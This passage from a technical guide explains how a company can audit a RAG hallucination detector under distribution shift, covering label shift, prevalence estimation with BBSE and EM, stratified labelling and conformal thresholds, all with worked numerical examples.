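A good fit does not prove label shift, however. The table gives three explanations of the same 10,000 scores.

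| Score range | All answers | Hallucinated, label shift | Hallucinated, covariate shift | Hallucinated, higher FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above high threshold | 718 | 634 | 653 | 200 |
| High to chosen threshold | 1,392 | 634 | 732 | 200 |
| Chosen to low threshold | 1,452 | 190 | 242 | 60 |
| Below low threshold | 6,438 | 127 | 167 | 40 |
| **Hallucination rate** | | 15.9% | 17.9% | 5% |
| **Recall** | | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
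| **FPR** | | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| **Precision** | | 60% | 66% | 19% |

In the label-shift column, hallucinated answers are spread across the score ranges as they were in validation. In the covariate-shift column, each score range has the same share of hallucinations as in validation. In the last column, the hallucination rate is still 5%, but about 1,090 supported answers now have scores typical of hallucinations, perhaps because a new generator paraphrases more. The score histogram is identical in all three cases, so no test on the scores alone can tell them apart, however many answers the company logs.

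Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data determine a classifier's deployment accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determine P(Y | X) in deployment. Their method estimates accuracy as the share of deployment examples whose confidence exceeds a cut-off fitted on validation data. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets, but they note that it must fail on some shifts. For the company, it would give the same estimate in every column, although the detector's true accuracy is 88% under label shift and 82% with the higher FPR.

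Using embeddings as well as scores helps narrow down the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence, resample the validation data to match it, and repeat the tests. If the difference in embeddings disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If it remains, they conclude that the inputs have changed and use the scores to check whether prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 images, the procedure identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. But a change in inputs can leave FPR at 0.10 or raise it to 0.18, and the procedure does not show which has happened.

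Release records can help show which explanation is more likely. On news summaries from RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo, when used as an evaluator, overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small generators and 0.8 for large ones. A company that has just switched to a smaller generator may therefore see more false alarms as well as more hallucinations.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If π has risen to 15.9%, the company needs to re-estimate the hallucination rate, which it can do from the flag rate. If FPR has risen to 0.18, the company needs a new threshold, and the same calculation would overstate π threefold. For the internal tool, an answer is worth reviewing if its chance of being hallucinated is above one in three. Under label shift, 88% and 46% of answers in the top two score ranges would be hallucinated, so both ranges would be worth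 reviewing. With the higher FPR, the shares would be 28% and 14%, so neither range would be worth reviewing.

Labelling 100 randomly chosen flagged answers would distinguish these two cases. The company would expect about 60 hallucinations under label shift and 19 with the higher FPR. The sample would not reliably distinguish label shift from covariate shift, under which the company would expect 66.

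### Designing a labelled audit

Labeling only the flagged answers measures the detector's precision but not how many hallucinations it misses. An audit therefore needs separate random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, with each label weighted by the number of answers it represents.

In the original deployment case, the detector flagged 1,350 answers and passed 8,650, including 100 hallucinations. Suppose the company labels 200 answers from each group and finds 59 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 2 among the unflagged ones, which is about what it should expect. Each labeled answer represents 6.75 answers in the flagged group and 43.25 in the unflagged group, so the company estimates that the detector caught 398 hallucinations and missed 87.

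| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 24–36% |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Missed hallucinations | 87 | About 18–273 |
| Recall | 0.82 | About 0.59–0.96 |

The audit estimates precision and FPR well, but its results are consistent with a recall of either 0.60 or 0.95. The recall interval uses the method recommended in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), which compares nine methods. The method combines each group's labels with a weak prior to get a distribution over the number of hallucinations in that group. It then draws many pairs of values, one from each distribution, calculates recall for each pair, and keeps the middle 95% of the recall values.

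The usual normal approximation works poorly with so few positives. In Webber's simulations of legal document searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The company has about a 10% chance of finding no hallucinations in its 200 unflagged answers, and the approximation would then give a recall of exactly 1 with no uncertainty. Webber points out that judging a system by its estimated recall alone creates an incentive to label fewer answers, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a miss.

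#### Sampling just below the threshold

About 98% of the uncertainty in recall comes from the unflagged sample, so the company should label more unflagged answers and fewer flagged ones. It should also sample more heavily just below the chosen threshold, because hallucinations are more common there. The 1,485 answers between the low and chosen thresholds include 60 hallucinations (4%), compared with 40 (0.6%) among the 7,165 answers below the low threshold.

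| Allocation of 400 labels | Flagged | Just below threshold | Further below | Standard error of precision | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 54 | 59 | 287 | 6 points | 0.09 |
| Equal split, flagged and unflagged | 200 | 34 | 166 | 3 points | 0.11 |
| More labels just below threshold | 100 | 100 | 200 | 5 points | 0.08 |

Splitting labels equally between flagged and unflagged answers is worse for estimating recall than a simple random sample because it uses too many labels on flagged answers. Reducing the error from 0.11 to 0.08 with an equal split would take about 700 labels. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from moving labels to unflagged answers, and the rest comes from concentrating labels on answers near the threshold.

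Without the weights, the audit can give the wrong recall. Suppose it finds 30 hallucinations among the 100 flagged answers, 4 among the 100 just below the threshold and 1 among the 200 further below. The raw counts give a recall of 30/35, or 0.86. Weighting each hallucination by the number of answers it represents gives an estimated 405 caught and 95 missed, for a recall of 0.81. The one hallucination in the last group represents 36 answers, so finding one more there would reduce the estimate to 0.76.

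The company should also check answers with low scores, because they may include a new kind of hallucination that the detector fails to recognise. It could sort the unflagged answers with a second detector, which may give such cases higher scores. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this approach in a simulation with 1.7 million online comments and a keyword filter that caught a third of the toxic ones. A language model scored the comments that the filter had passed, and the researchers divided them into bins by score. They labelled a few comments in each bin, then used the remaining labels in the bins where this pilot showed the most variation. The best designs reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. The language model's errors made the estimate less precise but did not bias it, because human labels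 determined which comments counted as toxic.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, which gives each item its own probability of selection and weights its label by the inverse of that probability. But no sampling design removes the problem that misses are rare. With simple random sampling, the company would have to label about 4,200 of its 8,650 unflagged answers to estimate the number of misses to within 20%.

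### Annotator disagreement

These intervals assume that the labels are correct. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of supported answers as hallucinated, the 8,550 supported answers that the detector passed would add about 86 apparent misses to the 100 real ones. Measured recall would then be 0.69 instead of 0.80, even if the company labelled all 10,000 answers.

A second annotator can recheck every unflagged answer that the first marks as hallucinated, because there will be few of them. To find hallucinations that the first annotator overlooked, the second also has to label a random share of the other answers.

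Annotators sometimes disagree because the definition leaves room for judgement, such as whether a paraphrase that drops a minor qualification is still supported. In the data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people labelled each comment. Counting a comment as toxic when at least half of them called it toxic gave a rate of 5.9%, and requiring a larger majority lowered the rate. The hallucination rate also depends on the voting rule, so an audit should use the same rule and instructions as the validation set.

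A change in the labelling standard can look like a change in the detector. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in the boundary between classes "concept shift" and describes it as the hardest kind of shift to handle. To check for it, the company can ask its auditors to relabel some of the old validation answers without seeing the original labels.

### From observed pattern to remedy

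Once both datasets have labels, the company can test separately for changes in the inputs, the hallucination rate and the scores within each class, as *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) proposes. The audit contains only about 35 hallucinated answers, so the test on their scores will detect only large changes, and the company should combine it with the evidence from the logs.

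| Observed pattern | Likely shift | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate changes, a mixture of the validation histograms fits, and audited recall and FPR match validation | Label shift | Re-estimate the hallucination rate and recompute thresholds that depend on it |
| Embeddings or a domain classifier reveal a change, but audited error rates and precision hold | Harmless covariate shift | Keep the threshold |
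| Mix of document types changes, but error rates within each type hold | Covariate shift that changes overall error rates | Reweight validation data by type, or set a threshold for each type |
| Flag rate rises, precision falls and audited FPR is higher | Score shift among supported answers | Check chunking and claim splitting, then set a new threshold with new labels |
| Flag rate is steady or lower, and the audit finds more misses just below the threshold | Score shift among hallucinated answers | Set a new, probably lower, threshold with new labels |
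| Many hallucinated answers score as low as typical supported ones | Score shift that damages the ranking | Retrain or replace the detector |
| Auditors disagree with the original labels on old validation answers | Changed labelling standard | Agree on instructions and relabel before moving the threshold |

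## Correcting the threshold for a changed hallucination rate

If only the hallucination rate has changed, a team can correct its threshold without labelling any new answers. The team estimates the new rate from the detector's output on live traffic, adjusts the old probabilities to match that rate, and then chooses the threshold again.

### Estimating the new rate from the flag rate

Under label shift, recall and FPR keep their validation values. The company can count its flags, so π is the only unknown in the earlier formula, flag rate = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π). Solving for it gives

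π = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

With a flag rate of 13.5%, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

The raw flag rate would be a poor estimate of the hallucination rate, π. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flag rate is too high when π is below FPR / (FPR + miss rate) and too low when π is above it. For the company, that point is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or one third.

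Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It is also the two-class case of Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues developed for any number of classes. BBSE uses only a classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be biased or uncalibrated. It finds a weight w for each class, equal to the class's share of deployment data divided by its share of validation data. The company has one equation for flagged answers and one for passed answers, with coefficients from its 1,000 validation answers:

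0.16 × w(hallucinated) + 0.08 × w(supported) = 0.135

0.04 × w(hallucinated) + 0.72 × w(supported) = 0.865

The solution is 0.25 for hallucinated answers and 1.1875 for supported ones. Hallucinations are a quarter as common as in validation, so π is 0.25 × 20%, or 5%.

With these weights, the company can rerun any threshold rule on its old validation data. If each hallucinated answer counts as 0.25 of an answer and each supported one as 1.1875, the chosen threshold flags 40 hallucinated and 95 supported answers, for an F1 of 0.43. The high threshold flags 20 hallucinated and 9.5 supported answers, for an F1 of 0.50. Both F1 scores match those in deployment, and computing them does not require calibrated probabilities.

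Besides label shift, BBSE requires that every class in deployment also appear in the validation data and that recall differ from FPR. The estimated π can fall below zero. For the company, a flag rate of 9% would give −1.4%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, but an estimate well below zero is a warning that FPR has probably fallen and that the shift is not a pure label shift.

### How precise the estimate is

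The flag rate, recall and FPR are all estimates. Lee and colleagues combine their sampling errors in one formula, given here with hallucination as the positive class:

variance of π = (A + B + C) / (recall − FPR)²

A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / deployed answers

B = (1 − π)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / supported validation answers

C = π² × recall × (1 − recall) / hallucinated validation answers

| Source of error | Sample | Value | Share of total |
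|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (A) | 10,000 deployed answers | 0.000012 | 10% |
| FPR (B) | 800 supported answers | 0.000102 | 88% |
| Recall (C) | 200 hallucinated answers | 0.000002 | 2% |

The square root of the sum is 0.0107. Dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for π runs from about 2% to 8%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment, which changes the interval to 1.8% to 7.9%.

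Logging more traffic would barely narrow the interval. Even with unlimited traffic, it would run from 2.2% to 7.8%, because nearly all of the error comes from the validation estimate of FPR. Labelling 800 more supported answers would narrow it to between 2.8% and 7.2%, while labelling 800 more hallucinated answers would leave it almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot sample of about ten answers from each class, then using its error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels between the classes. For the company, the best split is about 14 supported answers for every hallucinated one, but it needs more hallucinated answers to measure recall.

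The best threshold for flagging answers may not be the best one for estimating π. At the high threshold, with a recall of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.01, the company would flag 2.95% of deployed answers. The formula again gives π = 5%, but the interval is narrower, roughly 2.9% to 7.1%, because there are far fewer false alarms to subtract.

The variance formula treats answers as independent, which they may not be if many users ask about the same manual. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this by resampling. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and the team corrected the share it called similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, they redrew the 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for GPT-5.4's two accuracy rates, and recalculated the corrected share. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.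 The company could resample documents or users in the same way.

In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) criticises BBSE for returning a single figure that hides this uncertainty, and proposes a Bayesian version that produces a distribution over possible rates. This version also shares information between similar classes, which helps when there are many rare classes but does little when there are only two.

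#### When the detector flags almost nothing

A detector with very low recall can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge with a recall of about 0.2 that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The formula then estimates a failure rate of zero or less, but a judge with such low recall can easily flag nothing even when there are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the judge never raises a false alarm. With a recall of 0.2, it would flag none of 50 conversations about 60% of the time.

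*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured recall as the share of failure patterns that the judge caught, so that recall could not properly correct a flag rate measured per turn of conversation. Similarly, a company that flags whole answers needs the recall and FPR for whole answers, even if its checker works claim by claim.

### Converting old probabilities to the new rate

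Once the company has a new π, it can update its calibrated probabilities. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is hallucinated equal the overall odds of hallucination multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the answer's score is among hallucinated answers than among supported ones. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so only the overall odds need replacing:

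new odds = old odds × [new π / (1 − new π)] / [old π / (1 − old π)]

A drop in the hallucination rate from 20% to 5% multiplies the odds of hallucination by (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80), or 0.21. An old probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 0.21, so the new probability is 0.21/1.21 = 0.17. The table applies the same step to the company's four score ranges.

| Score range | Old probability | Old odds | New odds | New probability |
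|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above high threshold | 0.91 | 10 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| High to chosen threshold | 0.53 | 1.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Chosen to low threshold | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Below low threshold | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A team can instead leave its probabilities unchanged and divide the threshold's odds by 0.21. A threshold of 0.50 on the corrected probability is equivalent to 0.83 on the original one. The internal tool's threshold of one in three becomes 0.70, and the customer tool's threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.35. With Platt scaling, correcting the probabilities only requires adding the natural logarithm of 0.21, about −1.56, to the constant b.

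For the internal tool, only the top range is now worth reviewing, so the company should switch to the high threshold. Errors would cost $3,475 per 10,000 answers, compared with $5,750 at the chosen threshold. However, the detector would miss 300 of the 500 hallucinations instead of 100, which is acceptable only if a miss really costs no more than $10.

The uncertainty in π has little effect on the choice of threshold here. For the internal tool, the high threshold is the best of the three at any hallucination rate from 2% to 8%. For the customer tool, the chosen threshold is best over most of that range, but the high one is best below about 2.4%. A team can check whether the best threshold changes across the range of π before paying for a more precise estimate.

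### Expectation-maximisation and LEIP

BBSE reduces each answer to flagged or passed. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the full probabilities. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique that alternates between estimating unknown labels and updating the quantities that depend on them:

1. Start with the validation hallucination rate as the current estimate of π.
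2. Rescale the odds of every deployed answer from the validation rate to the current estimate.
3. Average the resulting probabilities. The average is the new estimate of π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always rescaling the original probabilities, until the estimate stops changing.

The company starts with an estimated hallucination rate of 20%. The old probabilities for its 10,000 deployed answers average 12.6%, which becomes the new estimate. Rescaling the old probabilities to a rate of 12.6% and averaging again gives 9.2%. The next two rounds give 7.5% and 6.6%, and after 13 rounds the estimate reaches 5.0%.

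Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

#### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats each probability as correct, so systematic errors affect every round. If the company's detector reported twice the correct odds for every answer, turning a probability of 0.50 into 0.67, EM would estimate the hallucination rate at about 15% instead of 5%.

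Alexandari and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the starting rate to the average predicted probability on the validation set instead of the share of answers labelled hallucinated. For the distorted detector, this average would be 26%. EM then recovers the original rate if nothing has changed. In the company's case, this would lower the wrong estimate from 15% to about 9%, still nearly twice the true rate.

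Calibration has to remove the remaining error. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all the log-odds by one number, so it cannot correct odds that are uniformly doubled. Alexandari and colleagues add a constant for each class and call the result bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, this is Platt scaling, whose constant b can undo the doubling exactly.

That constant made a large difference in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with severe simulated changes in class frequencies. With 8,000 validation images, the median squared error in EM's class weights was 0.00795 on raw scores, 0.00693 after temperature scaling and 0.00022 after bias-corrected scaling. BBSE's error was 0.00125 without calibration. BBSE is therefore the safer choice for uncalibrated scores, and EM for scores calibrated with a constant.

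The correction also improved decisions on photographs of the retina. In a test with 1,000 validation images, when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, rescaling the probabilities raised accuracy by 2.0 points with raw scores and by 4.65 points with bias-corrected scores. The test used image classifiers and simulated label shift, so the results support the method when its assumption holds but do not show whether that assumption holds for hallucinations.

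#### LEIP

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which estimates class shares by counting predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. LEIP first counts the most confident predictions without rescaling them. It then takes the remaining examples from most to least confident, rescales each one's probabilities to the class shares counted so far, and adds its predicted class to the count. Finally, it rescales the probabilities of every example to the resulting shares and counts the predicted classes again.

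Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After bias-corrected calibration, LEIP consistently beat EM and RLLS (a refined version of BBSE). In one CIFAR-10 test with moderate shift, its squared error was less than half of EM's (0.00057 versus 0.00123). Without calibration, RLLS generally did better than LEIP on CIFAR-10.

LEIP assumes that the classifier is accurate and confident about most examples, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but not for many hallucination detectors. For the company's four score ranges, LEIP would estimate π at 3.0%, because it would count all 295 answers in the top range as hallucinated and all the others as supported. However, 300 of the 500 hallucinations are among the others. EM handles these answers better because it counts each one as a fraction of a hallucination.

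Zhang and colleagues also found that better estimates of class frequencies did not reliably produce better classifiers. Under their most extreme shifts, rescaling raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered the average recall across classes. If the company moved to the high threshold, its accuracy would likewise rise, but its recall would halve.

### Checking whether the scores fit

With one threshold, the formula has one equation and one unknown, so it always fits and can't test whether label shift holds. That test requires more of the score distribution. If label shift holds and π is 5%, the company's deployment histogram should equal 5% of the validation histogram for hallucinated answers plus 95% of the one for supported answers. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) describes this kind of mixture.

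Estimating π at several thresholds is a simple way to check whether label shift holds. If it does, the estimates should agree, apart from sampling error. The table compares the company's actual deployment with a hypothetical one in which a new generator makes subtler errors. In the hypothetical deployment, 10% of answers are hallucinated. Only 10% of these hallucinated answers score above the high threshold, 40% above the chosen one and 75% above the low one. Supported answers score as before.

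| Threshold | Flag rate, label shift | Estimated π | Flag rate, subtler errors | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.95% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Chosen | 13.5% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| Low | 28.35% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 7.5% |

In the second case, the flag rate at the chosen threshold is almost the same as before and gives a plausible estimate of 4.3%, but the other two thresholds give 2.3% and 7.5%. Under label shift, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time with samples of this size. All three estimates are below the true 10%, so their average would also be too low.

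A bad fit means that hallucinated answers, supported answers or both now score differently, and the company should not use the correction. Estimates that rise as the threshold falls suggest that hallucinations have moved to lower scores, but supported answers moving into the middle of the range could produce a similar pattern, and the company would need labels to tell which happened.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a broader check that uses the inputs themselves. The company would weight its validation answers by 0.25 and 1.1875, then use maximum mean discrepancy to compare their embeddings with those of deployed answers. Under label shift, the weighted validation answers should match the deployed ones, so a difference larger than sampling error is evidence against the assumption. The check can detect changes in topic or style that do not change the scores.

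A rise in FPR can produce the same histogram as label shift, as in the case of the 21.1% flag rate, so a good fit does not prove label shift. Even the comparison between thresholds is impossible when the judge returns only verdicts.

### Where label shift is plausible in a retrieval system

Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the input. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a disease causing symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Hallucination fits this model less well, because the question, the passages and the generator produce the answer and together determine whether it is hallucinated. Harder questions can raise the hallucination rate and also change what hallucinations look like. Lipton and colleagues note that neither label shift nor covariate shift strictly holds when an unobserved factor affects both the input and the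 label, though label shift may still be a good approximation.

The assumption is safest when the team caused the shift itself by over-sampling hallucinations for the validation set, provided it sampled randomly within each class. If annotators instead found the extra hallucinations by reading answers that the detector had scored highly, the validation set would contain too many easy cases. Its hallucinated answers would not resemble those in live traffic, and measured recall would be too high.

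A new retriever is likely to change the kinds of hallucination as well as their number. With a poor retriever, the generator often receives no relevant passages and invents an answer that shares little with the ones it was given. A better retriever removes many of those cases, but it may still return passages about the wrong year or product, and the resulting errors are harder to detect.

Suppose the company's 20% hallucination rate in validation consisted of 10% blatant hallucinations, which the detector caught 95% of the time, and 10% subtle ones, which it caught 65% of the time. A better retriever reduces these to 1% and 4%. This lowers the hallucination rate to 5%, but it also lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.71. The flag rate would be 13.05%, from which the formula would estimate π at 4.4%. That is close enough to 5% for most purposes, but the detector would miss 145 hallucinations per 10,000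 answers instead of the 100 expected at a recall of 0.80. A good estimate of π therefore does not confirm that recall is unchanged.

Changes in FPR distort the estimate far more than changes in recall. At a true hallucination rate of 5%, the company would estimate 4.3% if recall fell by 0.10, but 18.6% if FPR rose by 0.10. A new generator that paraphrases more could easily raise FPR by that much.

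*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error from outdated rates is proportional to 1 / (recall − FPR). For the company, an FPR of 0.12 instead of 0.10 adds 2.7 points to the estimate. With a weaker detector, where recall minus FPR was only 0.30, the same change would add 6.3 points.

Lee and colleagues argue that teams can reuse a judge's error rates on new data if its verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using the same judge for answers from two models. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, recall minus FPR was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other on maths questions, but 0.18 for one and 0.53 for the other on biology questions. A team that used one set of error rates for both models in biology could confidently conclude that the worse model was better. The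 test used labels for correctness rather than groundedness, but it shows that a judge's error rates can be similar across models in one subject and differ in another. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model before sharing error rates between them.

Sometimes the hallucination rate changes by different amounts in different parts of the traffic. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a weaker assumption that allows the label rate to change within each subgroup, as long as examples of each class in that subgroup look as they did before. The company could treat news items and manuals as subgroups and apply the formula separately to each, with its own recall and FPR. The separate estimates would be less precise. If each type supplied half of the labels and half of the traffic, and both had the company's overall error rates, the interval for each would run from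 about 1% to 9%.

### The RAGTruth correction experiment

Godbole and Jia tested whether such corrections work across generators, using Bespoke-7B's scores on claims from six generators in the four parts of RAGTruth. They used labelled claims from one generator to correct the estimated hallucination rates of the other five, measured the average error, and repeated this with each generator as the source of labels.

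They compared the raw flag rate at a threshold of 0.5 with three alternatives. The first, adjusted counts, applies the formula above and sets results below 0% or above 100% to those limits. The second chooses a threshold at which the flag rate equals the labelled hallucination rate, so misses and false alarms cancel out (zero bias). The third uses the flag rate at the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, without further correction. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

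| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Adjusted counts | Threshold for zero bias | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news (summaries) | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO (answers to search questions) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp (text from business data) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Adjusted counts halved the error on MARCO but greatly increased it on the other three parts. Most of the increase occurred when the labels came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the two of the six generators that hallucinated least. When the labels came from one of the other four, the average error was 2.0 points on CNN/DM, 4.9 on recent news, 3.6 on MARCO and 11.6 on Yelp, which is better than no adjustment everywhere except on recent news.

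The errors were largest when Godbole and Jia estimated recall from GPT-3.5 on CNN/DM, where only 0.8% of claims were unsupported and they had very few to work with. The average error on the other generators was 65.6 points. The largest was 86.5 points, where the formula returned 100% for a generator with a true rate of 13.5%. The formula returns 100% only if the estimated recall is no higher than the new generator's flag rate, which was at most 18%. The estimated recall was therefore at most 18%, while Bespoke-7B's recall on this part over all six generators was 63%. Chance probably explains much of this gap, though the few errors that a strong generator makes may also be harder to catch.

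Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the generator with the fewest errors. The results of doing so are unpredictable and can be good. On MARCO, GPT-4 had the lowest error rate of all, 0.6%, and using its labels reduced the average error from 16.5 points to 5.6. The advice matters most to a company that upgrades its generator and then wants to estimate recall from the new model's rare mistakes.

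The balanced-accuracy threshold did badly because balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare hallucinations are, so most flags can be false alarms. The company's chosen threshold has the highest balanced accuracy of its three, but it flags 13.5% of answers when 5% are hallucinated.

The threshold for zero bias had the lowest average error on all four parts, but it would not have been the best choice for the company. Suppose a threshold between the high and chosen ones has a recall of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.07. In validation, misses and false alarms would be equal, so the flag rate would match the true rate of 20%. At the deployment rate of 5%, the same threshold would flag 10.3% of answers, about twice the true rate, because there would be fewer misses to offset the false alarms. Adjusted counts would give the correct rate of 5%.

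A zero-bias threshold becomes inaccurate as the hallucination rate moves away from its validation value, even if recall and FPR stay the same. Adjusted counts can handle any change in the rate, but only if recall and FPR stay the same, which they did not on RAGTruth. A company that has over-sampled hallucinations for validation and kept its generator should therefore use adjusted counts. If the generator has changed, the company still needs to label some of the new answers, whichever method it uses.

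## Conformal thresholds and what they guarantee

A company that labels new answers can use them to set a threshold with a mathematical bound on its error rate. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this using the ranks of the scores on these labelled calibration answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the bound holds for any model and any distribution of scores, so the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. The bound does require the calibration answers and later answers to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Random samples from the same stable traffic meet this condition.

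### Deriving the recall bound from ranks

Suppose a team has n hallucinated calibration answers and wants to miss at most a share α of new hallucinations. It sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, rounding down to a whole number.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every answer that scores at or above it.

To see why this works, add one new hallucinated answer to the n old ones. If all n + 1 are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector misses it only if it scores below the k-th lowest calibration score, which happens only if it has one of the k lowest ranks. Therefore

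probability of a miss = k / (n + 1) ≤ α

The company has 200 hallucinated validation answers. For a recall of 90%, α is 0.10 and α(n + 1) is 20.1, which rounds down to k = 20. The probability of a miss is then 20/201, or 9.95%. Rounding up to k = 21 would raise it to 21/201, or 10.4%, slightly above the 10% limit.

The same correction applies to the simpler rule, which sets the threshold at the 160th highest score for a recall of 0.80. That score is the 41st lowest, so the miss probability is 20.4%. The conformal threshold is one rank lower, at the 161st highest score.

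If α(n + 1) is less than 1, there is no valid k and the team has to flag every answer. A 90% recall target therefore needs at least 9 calibration hallucinations, and a 95% target needs at least 19. The team must not have used these hallucinations to train the detector.

Tied scores can push recall above the target and cause more false alarms, because the detector flags every answer that scores exactly at the threshold. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to retrieved passages, aiming to keep a chosen share of the relevant ones. GPT-4o's relevance ratings took few distinct values, so the rule kept about 85% to 87% of the relevant passages even when the target was lower. With embedding similarity, which varies more finely, the share kept followed the target closely.

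### Bounding false alarms instead

The same method can limit the FPR by using supported answers. To keep the FPR at or below 0.10, the company sorts the scores of its 800 supported answers and flags only new answers that score above the 80th highest. A new supported answer then has an 80/801 chance of being flagged, or just under 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this rule for detecting outliers when the calibration data contain only normal examples. The company can set this threshold without labelled hallucinations, but the rule doesn't guarantee a minimum recall.

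A company may want both a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The recall bound requires a threshold that catches 181 of the 200 validation hallucinations, while the FPR bound gives a threshold close to the company's chosen one, which catches 160. No single threshold meets both targets. The conformal method gives answers between the two thresholds both labels, meaning that neither "hallucinated" nor "supported" can be ruled out. In validation, about 21 hallucinated answers and up to 120 supported ones fall into this range. The method does not specify how to handle them, but the company could send them to a reviewer. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that users may be disappointed if a two-class system often returns both labels, and suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful.

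### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 10% limit on misses applies to the average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The company has only one, and the threshold from that set may be too high or too low. For continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates show that recall over unlimited future traffic has an exact Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution.

For the company, this distribution is Beta(181, 20), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would produce a recall between 0.86 and 0.94. With 500 hallucinations in deployment, recall in that range would mean between about 31 and 72 expected misses. The threshold's true recall has a 47% chance of being below 0.90.

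In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set a threshold on each of 1,000 simulated datasets so that the measured error rate was at most 5%. The true error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

Their solution is to choose a stricter rank, so that the true error rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. Applied to recall, the rule is to use the largest k for which

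P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ

The true miss rate exceeds α only if fewer than k calibration hallucinations come from the lowest-scoring α share of all hallucinations. The number from that share follows a binomial distribution, which gives the formula. The table compares the two guarantees for the company, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| | Average guarantee | High-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|
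| Rank of threshold (k) | 20 | 13 |
| Validation hallucinations flagged (of 200) | 181 | 188 |
| Average recall | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Chance that true recall is below 0.90 | 47% | 3% |

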